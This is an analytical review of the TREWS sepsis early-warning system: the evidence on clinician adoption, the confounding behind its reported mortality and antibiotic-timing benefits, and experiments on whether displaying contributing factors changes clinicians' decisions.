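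The preprint's most direct measure of workload, new admissions to a unit over three hours, gives little support to workload as an explanation for the difference. After adjustment, providers were about as likely to evaluate an alert in time when their unit had many new admissions as at other times (a ratio of 0.99), and about as likely to dismiss one (0.98). Before adjustment, they dismissed fewer alerts during busy periods (0.83), perhaps because emergency departments, where dismissals were rare, had more of those periods. New admissions imperfectly reflect how busy one physician is, particularly on a ward where existing patients account for most of the work.

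Ancker and colleagues also found no link between clinicians' workload and whether they accepted alerts. They measured workload by the number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year, which doesn't show how busy any single shift was. Even so, two studies using different measures did not find an effect of workload, and both found that clinicians responded less when they received more alerts.

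### Dispositional, learned and situational trust

The preprint groups some of these explanations under three kinds of trust described in research on automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* defines dispositional trust as a person's general tendency to trust automated systems, which exists before they use a particular one. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and how confident users are in their own judgment at a particular moment.

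Three invented physicians show the difference:

- The first tries every new tool and answers TREWS alerts from the day it arrives. That is dispositional trust.
- The second ignores the icon for weeks, until it flags a patient whose sepsis the physician had missed, and answers promptly afterwards. That is learned trust.
- The third works in both settings. In the emergency department, this physician takes an alert on a new patient seriously, but on the ward dismisses a similar alert because the patient has been stable for days. That is situational trust.

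In the preprint's data, the first two physicians would look alike by the end of the second month because both would have a recent evaluation. The third physician's behavior would appear as a difference between emergency and inpatient care. Henry and colleagues did not directly measure any of the three kinds of trust. An evaluation doesn't reliably indicate any of them either, because a provider may respond to an alert out of duty or to clear the icon.

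The cause of the gap matters mainly for how a hospital should respond. If the gap comes from learned trust, the simulated practice that the researchers propose could help inpatient staff catch up. If it comes from the situation, practice would help less, and the hospital might need a different alert policy or page for inpatient providers, which the researchers also suggest. At MemorialCare, a health system that adopted the Bayesian Health tool, the company met with emergency, inpatient, intensive care and quality staff to design workflows, and clinicians approved them before the launch, according to MedCity News (2026). This approach addresses the situation directly, but MedCity News gives no response rates by unit, so whether it narrowed the gap is unknown.

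Emergency medicine may attract or train more physicians who are comfortable with protocols and software. If that explains the gap, neither remedy is likely to narrow it much.

### Patients without the familiar signs

Providers evaluated alerts just as promptly when patients lacked the familiar signs of sepsis, but they dismissed more of them. Henry and colleagues looked at three signs before the alert:

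- a lactate above 2.0 mmol/L
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microliter
- a temperature above 38.0 °C or below 36.0 °C

Key signs counted as "absent" if the patient had no more than one of the three. A patient with a lactate of 5 but a normal temperature and white cell count therefore falls into the group without key signs. A patient with a fever whose blood tests had not come back presumably does too.

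When sepsis patients had one or none of the signs rather than at least two, providers were about as likely to evaluate the alert on time (ratio 0.99) but more likely to dismiss it (adjusted ratio 1.28). If providers dismissed 26 of 100 alerts on patients with at least two signs, they would dismiss about 33 of 100 on otherwise similar patients with one or none.

This result is discouraging for an early warning system. A physician is likely to suspect sepsis without help in a patient with a fever, a high lactate and a high white cell count. The alert can help more when those signs are missing and the model has detected a less obvious pattern, but providers found these alerts the least persuasive. The researchers in the interview study warned that providers may reject alerts that come too early to verify at the bedside.

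However, the evidence is weaker than the adjusted ratio suggests. Before adjustment, the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.19, so providers dismissed almost the same share of alerts in both groups. The difference appears only when the model adjusts for other differences between patients. One possible reason is that patients without key signs were more often in the emergency department, where test results were still pending and providers dismissed few alerts. The unadjusted ratio would then hide a real tendency to dismiss these patients' alerts within each setting.

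Adjusting for severity also complicates the comparison. The researchers measured severity with the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II, which includes temperature and white cell count. If two patients have equal scores but only one has the key signs, the other must be ill in some other way, such as having failing kidneys or reduced consciousness. The adjusted ratio may therefore partly reflect patients with a competing explanation for their illness.

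Some of the dismissals may also have been correct, because the retrospective rules may be less accurate for patients who lack the usual signs. The preprint does not report accuracy separately for this group.

The contributing factors would have been most useful for patients without the familiar signs of sepsis, such as fever and a high white cell count. A page that listed a rising creatinine and a fast breathing rate would at least have given the provider something to check. But a provider who expects the familiar signs might dismiss an alert that didn't list them. The preprint can't show which happened more often.

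### Sicker patients and younger patients

Providers dismissed alerts more often on sicker patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be especially dangerous. At the adjusted ratio of 1.46, they would have dismissed about 23 of 100 alerts on sepsis patients with below-median severity and 34 of 100 on those above the median. Unlike the result for missing signs, this one was already clear before adjustment, when the ratio was 1.39.

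Henry and colleagues suggest that other serious conditions can mask sepsis or explain the same abnormal values. A patient with heart failure may have low blood pressure and poor kidney function without an infection. Clinicians also watch sicker patients more closely, and a provider may feel less need for an alert when a team is already treating the patient for something else.

Providers dismissed alerts on patients over 70 about 0.69 times as often as alerts on younger patients. If they dismissed 34 of 100 alerts on younger patients, they would dismiss about 23 of 100 on comparable older patients. The researchers had expected this, because older patients are more likely to deteriorate and providers may hesitate to rule out sepsis. With younger patients, providers may have given more weight to how well the patient looked.

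### The three shifts

Henry and colleagues conclude that providers were more likely to dismiss alerts in the evening and at night. They recommend extra support teams at peak hours. The ratios behind this conclusion have a problem:

| Time of alert | Dismissal before adjustment (95% confidence interval) | Dismissal after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 0.87 (0.74–0.99) | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) |
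| 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 1.04 (0.92–1.16) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 1.15 (1.03–1.29) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |

The three shifts cover the whole day, so every alert belongs to exactly one of them. If each ratio compares one shift with the other two, at least one ratio must be 1 or lower, because the shift with the fewest dismissals can't have more than the rest. One of the unadjusted ratios is below 1, but all three adjusted ratios are above it.

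The way the researchers built the model may explain why the ratios for all three shifts exceed 1. According to the preprint, the adjusted model included all the listed factors, and the list contains all three shifts. Analysts normally leave one category out and compare the others with it. With all three included, the software can compare each shift with a hypothetical alert that belongs to no shift, so all three ratios can exceed 1. The preprint does not name a reference shift, so this explanation is a guess.

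If the adjusted ratios share a baseline, they can be compared by dividing 1.20 by 1.12. The result is about 1.07, which would mean providers dismissed 30 alerts in the evening for every 28 in the daytime. The intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The unadjusted figures show more dismissals at night than by day, but differences in patients and providers could account for that. A hospital would need better evidence before changing its night staffing because of this finding.

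### Comparisons the study could not make

There were too few inpatient alerts for the researchers to separate medical from surgical units, so readers can't rank individual units from the preprint. An alert may mean very different things on different units. After an operation, for example, a fever and a high white cell count may be part of normal recovery, so surgeons might have good reason to dismiss more alerts than physicians on a medical ward. The inpatient average could hide a unit where clinicians used TREWS as readily as those in the emergency department.

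The model also omits hospital and calendar month. The five hospitals started at different times and had different champions. If a hospital with unusually enthusiastic staff also had a large share of emergency alerts, some of the effect of that enthusiasm would appear in the model as an effect of being an emergency provider.

The TREWS analysis does not separate physicians from nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept warnings about drug interactions and allergies, though each group accepted fewer than 1% of them. They found no clear difference for clinical reminders, which are more similar to sepsis alerts.

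The requirement of a long antibiotic course removed 572 of the 3,035 patients with a timely evaluation, which may have affected the dismissal ratios. Patients whose alert a provider had confirmed were probably more likely to complete a long course, so the requirement may have removed a larger share of the dismissed alerts than of the confirmed ones. If this effect was larger in one setting than the other, it would change the ratio of 0.47, but the published figures don't show whether the ratio would rise or fall.

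The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random samples drawn from the data. The preprint does not mention keeping each provider's alerts together in these samples, whereas Ancker and colleagues accounted for repeated observations of the same clinician. One physician's habits can influence dozens of alerts, so 2,463 alerts carry less information than 2,463 independent decisions would. The emergency department's ratio of 0.47 is far enough from 1 that a wider interval would still exclude 1. The interval for missing signs, whose ratio is 1.28, already begins at 1.06, so a wider one might include 1.

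## Treatment timing and patient outcomes after an alert was confirmed

Flagged sepsis patients had their first antibiotic ordered sooner, and died in the hospital less often, when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours. The adoption preprint reports antibiotic timing, and the third Johns Hopkins study, the outcome study, reports deaths, organ failure and length of stay. Both papers group patients by how a provider responded to the alert. Every patient in both analyses had an alert, so the results can't show what would have happened without one.

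### Hours from the alert to the first antibiotic order

Henry and colleagues measured timing in the 3,775 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. They estimated differences in the median wait using quantile regression, so a few patients with very long waits have little influence on the results.

| Comparison | Reduction in median hours before adjustment (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in median hours after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
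|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation within three hours, against none | 1.28 (1.02–1.50) | 1.12 (0.87–1.30) |
| Confirmation within three hours, against dismissal or no evaluation by then | 1.90 (1.74–2.02) | 1.85 (1.66–2.00) |

The preprint gives these differences but not the medians themselves. A fall from four hours to just over two would look the same in the table as a fall from eight hours to just over six, though only the first would bring the typical patient under three hours. The measured time also ends at the order, and a patient may wait longer for the first dose.

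The two rows together show that patients with a dismissed alert waited longer for treatment than patients with a confirmed one. Dismissals count as evaluations in the first row but fall into the comparison group in the second, where the gap is wider. Opening the page and answering promptly therefore went with the fastest treatment only when the provider also believed that the patient had sepsis.

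A physician's belief that a patient has sepsis can lead to both the confirmation and the antibiotic order. For example, a physician might examine a feverish man at 9:50 and already suspect sepsis when the alert appears at 10:00. The physician confirms the alert at 10:15 and orders antibiotics at 10:20. Another physician, whose patient has a less obvious infection, dismisses a 10:00 alert and orders antibiotics at 12:15, when a scan shows an abscess. The first order came almost two hours sooner, but the alert may have made no difference for either patient.

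Adjusting for patient, unit and provider factors hardly changed the estimated link between confirming an alert and giving antibiotics sooner. Either those factors explain little of the difference in treatment time, or the most important factors, such as how convinced the physician was at the bedside, are missing from the record. Excluding patients who received no antibiotics within 24 hours probably made the difference smaller, since the longest waits would mostly have followed dismissed or unanswered alerts.

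Later announcements by Bayesian Health (2026) and Cleveland Clinic (2025) give a larger figure from the 2022 research, a lead time of "5.7 hours earlier." Cleveland Clinic is a hospital group that uses Bayesian Health's software and has invested in the company. Neither announcement explains what the alert came 5.7 hours before. An alert can precede an event by 5.7 hours without treatment starting 5.7 hours sooner than it otherwise would have.

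### Deaths, organ failure and length of stay

The outcome study covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS flagged before they started antibiotics.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,220 | 2,657 |
| Died in the hospital | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Raised lactate | 75% | 61% |

The unadjusted difference in death rates was 4.6 percentage points. It fell to 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) after the researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. Recorded differences between the patients accounted for more than a quarter of the original gap.

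The relative reduction in mortality is 18.7% (interval 9.4% to 27.0%) in the study's abstract and 18.2% in its results table. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but it explains why later articles quote different figures for the same finding. If timely confirmation caused the entire 3.3-point reduction, it would avert one death for about every 30 patients.

Patients with a timely confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter hospital stays. These results don't independently support the mortality finding, because they come from the same two groups of patients. Anything else that made the confirmed group more likely to survive would probably have reduced their organ failure and shortened their stays too.

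Among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, the adjusted difference in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 8.3). The researchers concluded that hospitals could identify the patients who would benefit most from early treatment at the time of the alert. But the interval is wide and includes the smaller figure of 3.3, so the increase could be due to chance. The same relative reduction also produces a larger absolute reduction in a group with more deaths. If about 25% of patients would otherwise die, a relative reduction of 18.2% comes to 4.5 percentage points.

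Confirming an alert could save lives most obviously by speeding up antibiotics. If faster antibiotics explained the whole difference in mortality, and the gap of 1.85 hours held for these patients too, each hour saved would have to lower mortality by about 1.8 percentage points. That is not implausible, though the evidence on how much each hour matters is weak. Bayesian Health's announcement uses a much higher figure, a drop in survival of up to 7.6% for each hour of delay. At that rate, 1.85 hours would change mortality by about 14 percentage points, more than four times the difference in the outcome study.

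### Dismissed, unanswered and late

The comparison group was a varied set of 2,657 patients without a confirmation within three hours. For 1,840 of them, a provider dismissed the alert or nobody answered it. For the other 817, a provider confirmed sepsis after three hours.

Clinicians may have left an alert unanswered because nobody saw the icon, or because the team was too busy resuscitating the patient to fill in a page. Some late confirmations may have come from slow providers, and others from patients who did not clearly have sepsis until later. The 19.2% death rate averages over all these situations, so it can't show which ones put patients at risk.

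Comparing the 4,220 timely confirmations with the 817 late ones would come closer to testing whether promptness matters, since providers eventually agreed with the alert in both groups. Even then, patients whose sepsis emerged slowly, or who became much sicker after the alert, might be overrepresented among the late confirmations. Very early deaths also create a small bias, because providers have less time to confirm the alert when a patient dies an hour after it, so these patients are more likely to fall into the comparison group.

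### Patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize

Confirmed patients were those whose provider recognized sepsis, with or without help from the alert. Sepsis seems to have been easier to recognize in this group, since 75% had a raised lactate, a familiar sign of sepsis, compared with 61% of the others.

A raised lactate usually indicates more severe illness, so this difference alone would make the confirmed group look worse. Adjusting for presentation and severity should deal with much of it. Differences missing from the record are harder to adjust for, such as how easily a physician can identify the infection. A patient who arrives with a cough, a fever and a clear pneumonia on the X-ray has an infection that the physician can name and treat with a suitable drug. Another patient with the same blood pressure and lactate may have an infection that nobody can find. The second patient's alert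 is less likely to be confirmed promptly, and that patient may be more likely to die whether or not TREWS is running.

Providers also differ, and the outcome study did not adjust for their characteristics. The preprint's timing analysis did adjust for whether the provider worked in the emergency department and had recently evaluated an alert. A physician who checks the patient list often may also notice a falling blood pressure sooner, order the right tests and call for help earlier. On a well-staffed shift, the whole team may do these things better. Patients whose providers answered alerts would then do better even if the alerts had no effect.

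The retrospective rules rely on clinicians' orders, which could also bias the death rates. A mildly ill patient may be included in the study only because of orders that followed a confirmation. An equally ill patient whose provider dismissed the alert, and who recovered without those orders, would be left out.

If 400 of the 4,220 confirmed patients were borderline cases of this kind and 16 of them died, excluding them would raise the confirmed group's death rate from 14.6% to 15.7% and shrink the unadjusted gap from 4.6 percentage points to 3.5. The real number of such patients is unknown.

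### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

The E-value puts a number on the concern about unmeasured confounding. It is the smallest strength that a hidden factor would need, in its links with both the exposure (here, timely confirmation) and the outcome (death), to explain away a result completely. The formula uses a risk ratio R, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

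A relative reduction of 18.2% means that confirmed patients died at 0.818 times the rate of the others, so R is 1 ÷ 0.818, or 1.222. The E-value is then 1.222 + √(1.222 × 0.222) = 1.74. At the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, a 9.4% reduction, R is 1.104 and the E-value is about 1.44.

An unmeasured factor could account for the whole estimate if, after the researchers' adjustments, it was about 1.7 times as common in one group as in the other and also multiplied the risk of death by about 1.7. Ratios of about 1.45 could be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. If one ratio were lower, the other would have to be higher.

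These are minimum strengths, and a real factor would usually need somewhat stronger links. In the following invented example, an infection that is hard to locate doubles the risk of death, and confirming an alert helps nobody:

| | Confirmed in time | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a hard-to-locate infection | 30% | 60% |
| Deaths among patients with an obvious infection | 11% | 11% |
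| Deaths among patients with a hard-to-locate infection | 22% | 22% |
| Deaths overall | 14.3% | 17.6% |

The difference is 3.3 points, or almost 19% in relative terms, which is nearly identical to the published result.

Differences of this size between the groups are realistic. Among unconfirmed patients, 39% did not have a raised lactate, 1.56 times the 25% among confirmed patients, and lactate is only one of the signs by which clinicians recognize sepsis. The groups may differ even more in hospital setting. If four in five alerts came from the emergency department, the response rates estimated from the preprint imply that inpatients made up about 12% of timely confirmations and 31% of the remaining alerts. But because inpatients are a minority in both groups, they would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to die as comparable emergency patients for setting alone to explain the result.

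The mortality result has an E-value of 1.74, so it could hold up under weak confounding, but a moderately strong hidden factor, or several weaker ones acting together, could explain it away. An E-value can't show whether such a factor exists. The most likely candidates are how obvious the sepsis was and how attentive the provider was, both of which are closely tied to confirming an alert.

### Why the researchers compared patients after launch

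The researchers defend their design by noting that they used only data from after TREWS was deployed. A study comparing sepsis patients treated before and after deployment could find fewer deaths for reasons unrelated to the alert. For example, the hospital might have hired more nurses, adopted a new antibiotic policy or begun diagnosing sepsis in milder cases. Comparing patients from the same period avoids much of this problem.

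The argument is sound but incomplete. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, also criticizes before-and-after studies because they cannot separate an algorithm's effect from the effects of other changes made at the time. But the review notes that the TREWS result may reflect residual confounding, because clinicians' responses were not randomized. The design removes differences between periods, but not differences between patients or between providers within the same period.

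For about a year during the rollout, only some of the five hospitals had the live alert. Before each launch, the model ran silently and could identify patients who would have triggered an alert, but clinicians didn't see these alerts. Researchers could also have compared all flagged patients between the live and silent periods, regardless of how providers answered, and used the staggered start dates to account for trends over time. This would not have been a randomized trial, but the result would have depended much less on which alerts providers chose to confirm.

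None of these comparisons would isolate the effect of the contributing factors, because every live alert came with the same kind of page. Even if timely confirmation saved lives, the listed factors might have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

### Antibiotics for patients without sepsis

The timing and mortality results cover only patients whom the researchers classified as having sepsis. If an alert led a physician to give antibiotics to someone who did not need them, neither analysis would include any resulting harm. Such harm could include allergic reactions, kidney damage, bowel infections and, over time, more resistant bacteria.

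Many patients were at risk of this. In the preprint, providers confirmed 8,587 alerts within three hours. Of these, 4,311 were for retrospective sepsis cases and 4,276 were for patients whom the rules did not classify as having sepsis. Some patients in the second group did have sepsis, because the rules misclassify some cases, and some would have received antibiotics without an alert.

Based on these counts, if timely confirmation averted one death for every 30 sepsis patients, clinicians would also confirm alerts for about 30 additional patients without retrospective sepsis. This might still be well worthwhile, since a few days of unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm than untreated sepsis. But a hospital can't judge this without knowing how many of these additional patients received extra treatment and what happened to them.

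Neither study measured unnecessary antibiotics, although Henry and colleagues consider this important for understanding the system's potential harms. Hospitals could have approximated it by counting how many flagged patients without sepsis started antibiotics and stopped them within two days, then comparing live and silent periods. A rise in these short courses after launch would suggest that the alert was prompting treatment clinicians soon judged unnecessary.

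### Studies that compared an alert with no alert

Research on other sepsis alerts comes closer to answering the question that the TREWS studies leave open. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies, with 19,580 emergency patients in total, that compared care with and without some kind of sepsis alert. Across the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of death with an alert was 0.81 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). For electronic alerts alone, it was 0.78 times (0.67 to 0.92). Patients with alerts also received antibiotics sooner and had shorter stays, but they were about as likely to need intensive care as patients without alerts (0.94 times, 0.79 to 1.13).

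Kim and colleagues' ratio of 0.81 is close to the TREWS figure of 0.82 but does not replicate it. Their ratio compares patients treated with and without an alert system, while the TREWS figure compares patients who all had an alert but differed in how the provider responded.

The combined figure also has problems. Only one of the 22 studies was a randomized trial, with 285 patients in the alert group and 313 in the control group. Most of the others were observational, and many compared an earlier period with a later one, the design the TREWS researchers wanted to avoid. The alerts also ranged from software to announcements broadcast in the emergency department, so the average may not apply to any particular system.

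*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a cluster-randomized trial, which randomizes groups of patients or staff instead of individuals, of a machine-learning alert at one hospital in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. The difference at three hours was about 5.5 percentage points.

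The Thai result is less striking than a reduction of 1.85 hours, but it is much better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. The trial assigned the alert to groups at random, so the alert group did not consist of the patients whose sepsis was most obvious or whose physicians were most willing to respond. But the trial tested a different model in a different health system, so its result can't be used as an estimate for TREWS.

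### A cohort study, often described as a trial

The outcome study is a prospective cohort study, in which the researchers followed patients forward in time and compared groups that formed through ordinary care. In a trial, they would have assigned patients, clinicians or hospitals to different conditions, for example by showing the alert for a random half of the flagged patients. "Prospective" refers only to when the data were gathered.

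Several later accounts blur this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, published in October 2026, calls the study "a prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality. Medical Device Network also calls it a "trial" and incorrectly reports that its results secured the FDA clearance. The clearance relied on the separate validation study in the FDA summary, which does not report deaths or treatment times.

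Causal wording is common too. According to *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a 2025 review, introducing TREWS led to antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner and an 18.2% decrease in mortality. The review also refers to patients "who responded promptly to the alert", although providers, not patients, responded. In its announcement, Cleveland Clinic likewise says that the model's performance and high adoption "led to" the 18% reduction. Both statements present a difference between two groups of flagged patients as an effect of installing the system.

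Bayesian Health says sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die "when clinicians act on Bayesian's alerts in time", and CIDRAP reports the finding in similar terms. But the study recorded whether a provider confirmed the alert, which is different from acting on it. A physician who treated the patient immediately but never opened the TREWS page would be in the unconfirmed group.

Both accounts mention more than 764,000 patient encounters, but the mortality comparison used 6,877 patients, less than 1% of that number. 24x7, a trade magazine, attributes the 18% reduction to data from "dozens of hospitals across the United States", though the published figure comes from five hospitals in one health system.

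### Results from Cleveland Clinic and MemorialCare

Hospitals outside Johns Hopkins have since reported results with the Bayesian Health software, mostly in announcements and interviews. Cleveland Clinic tested it at two hospitals and published figures for one of them, Fairview Hospital, where staff used it on more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025. Compared with older tools based on fixed signs of inflammation and organ failure, the hospital reported:

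- a tenfold decrease in false alerts
- 46% more sepsis cases identified
- a sevenfold increase in cases with an alert before antibiotics

These figures describe the alerts, and the announcement gives no results for deaths or time to treatment, saying only that earlier alerts provided "an opportunity to accelerate time to therapy". The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret without the starting number, because a rise from 10% of cases to 70% would matter far more to patients than a rise from 1% to 7%. Cleveland Clinic, which was already using the software at 13 hospitals, considered the results good enough to expand it to its other hospitals in Ohio and Florida.

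The only later mortality figures come from MemorialCare. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), James Leo, chief medical officer of its Physician Society, says the health system is seeing a 3.6% absolute reduction in mortality "when providers engage with the Bayesian flag". He also says that the time to antibiotics halves when they engage within the first hour, and that adoption in the emergency department is 90%. The article gives no number of patients, confidence interval or adjustment for severity, and cites no study.

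Leo's wording suggests the same comparison as in the outcome study, between patients whose provider engaged with the flag and patients whose provider did not. The similar result is therefore weak confirmation, because the same confounding could have produced both. High adoption may make the problem worse. If providers engage with 90 of every 100 flags, the comparison group is the ten patients whose flags they left alone, who may be unusual in ways that affect their survival.

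MemorialCare could test the claim with data it probably already has. If engagement caused a 3.6-point drop in mortality and providers engaged with 90% of flags, mortality among all flagged emergency patients should be about 3.2 points lower than among similar patients treated without the tool. A difference of that size should be detectable in a large enough group, regardless of which flags providers answered.

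## Whether showing the factors changed clinicians' decisions

The published TREWS studies can't show whether the starred factors changed any clinician's decision, because they include no alerts without stars and do not report who read the factors. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other medical software. In those most like TREWS, doctors followed a computer's advice about as often whether or not they saw the factors behind it.

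### How the display could change a decision

A star could point a clinician to something to check at the bedside. For example, if the page stars a breathing rate of 28, a physician can recount the patient's breaths and may notice labored breathing. Clinicians at the interview hospital valued this kind of check. Providers dismissed more alerts on sepsis patients without the familiar signs, perhaps because they had less to verify or because sepsis seemed unlikely. But a physician might go to the bedside because of the icon alone, and the organ-dysfunction list also includes findings to check.

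The display could also save providers time searching the chart by gathering the relevant results in one place. Providers evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour, but this is weak evidence that the display saved time. The hour includes the time before anyone noticed the icon, which was probably longer than the time spent on the page, and a provider can dismiss an alert in seconds without reading anything. Any time saved would come mostly from listing the values, since the stars would only help providers decide which value to look at first.

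A list of abnormal values could make an alert more persuasive whether or not the alert is right. Providers confirmed a quarter of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did not meet the retrospective rules for sepsis, possibly because the list persuaded them. But those rules missed some real cases, and the page also showed an estimated probability of sepsis, which may have been persuasive on its own. A cautious provider might also confirm a doubtful alert because missing sepsis seems worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it.

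Clinicians may find factors convincing mainly when the factors match what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular professionals, many participants liked a chart of the factors behind a prediction and felt that it agreed with their experience. One said of the top factor, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." A starred lactate on a TREWS page would also match what clinicians believe, both for a patient with sepsis and for one whose lactate is high after a seizure.

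### Why the display "may have" helped adoption

Henry and colleagues suggest in the preprint that context "may have" improved adoption. In the interviews, clinicians told them that understanding the model's calculations was not a main reason for using it. These two points do not conflict, because seeing a patient's results is different from understanding a calculation.

A clinician in *Be Really Careful about That* made a similar distinction. That study asked 15 physicians and nurses about prototype displays for a score that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The clinician contrasted a display that explains how the software reached its score with one that is "trying to help me take care of the patient". Some participants gave low priority to how the score was calculated, but became more interested when the information could guide care. One pointed out that knowing a score came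 mostly from age would not help, because nobody can change a patient's age.

The factors could also have mattered at first and less later. A new user might try TREWS because the page shows its inputs, but after 20 alerts go straight to the buttons, and not mention the factors in an interview six months later. Even if the factors were "not a main reason", they may have contributed a little.

If the preprint's suggestion is correct, the display led more providers to answer alerts. It would not follow that their answers became more accurate.

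### Experiments that added factors to a computer's advice

Researchers often add explanations to sepsis models but seldom test how the explanations affect clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of sepsis models for intensive care, includes 64 studies that reported some form of explanation. Few of these studies showed how the explanation would change clinicians' behavior.

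The experiment closest to a test of the TREWS stars is in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Eighty-six intensive care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for written cases of sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 of the 24 cases, some with no advice and others with doses chosen by other doctors, a dose recommended by an AI system, or the AI dose with the factors that most influenced it.

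| Information shown | Average change in fluid dose (ml/hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/minute) | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI dose with important factors | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the factors did not increase its influence. The factors also made no significant difference to the time spent on each case, so doctors may have read them very quickly or skipped them. Afterwards, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 2.2 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice. This is a reason to be cautious about the TREWS interviews, which also relied on clinicians' own accounts of what influenced them.

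The result may not apply fully to TREWS. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have influenced doctors as much as it could. Several doctors also said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, which should be a smaller problem with a sepsis alert that highlights lactate or blood pressure. Because nobody knows the best dose for each patient, the experiment measured how far doctors moved toward the advice, not whether they made better decisions.

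A smaller study had found much the same. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four sepsis patients from real records. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient and a plain text recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five most important factors, and for the fourth, a ranking of alternative treatments. They rated the AI more useful with the factor chart than with text alone, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33% without seeing the recommendation.

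That study could have missed a sizable effect. With 24 decisions in each condition, the margin of error around 42% is about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Everyone also saw the conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the software could have hidden an effect of the explanations or created the appearance of one.

The recordings show that the factors affected some clinicians' reasoning. One rejected a recommendation after failing to see why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would favor fluids over vasopressors. Another expected the AI to rely on a different measurement and spent extra effort working out where the advice came from. Explanations can thus change individual decisions in opposite directions without changing the overall rate of agreement.

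Imaging studies show a similar pattern, except among less expert readers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that led to the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. But Nagendran and colleagues cite a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved accuracy only for doctors who were not specialists in the task. If the same holds for sepsis, the stars might help a new resident more than an experienced emergency physician, but the TREWS analyses did not separate providers by seniority.

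### Explanations alongside wrong advice

A display that helped clinicians reject wrong advice would be worth having even if it never increased agreement, but the evidence for this benefit is weak. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier imaging research in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. Nagendran and colleagues describe a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. They also cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation. A poor explanation worked as well as a good one, as would be expected if explanations persuade people regardless of their content.

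Festor and colleagues studied how physicians respond to wrong advice in a more realistic setting, a simulated intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses and then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

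The screen always showed four kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the five most important factors. The experiment had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so it can't show whether they helped physicians catch the unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed recordings from the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses had worked properly. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times after unsafe advice and 704 times after safe advice. For each explanation the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

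Physicians looked at the factor ranking about three times as much as expected by chance, given its size on the screen. They looked at the most influential past cases about six times as much as expected by chance, but rated that explanation the least useful of the four.

Physicians also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. This is weak evidence against the idea that a suspicious recommendation prompts physicians to check again. But these physicians had finished assessing the patient before they saw the advice, whereas a TREWS alert could arrive before the provider had examined the patient.

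### Changing the form of the advice

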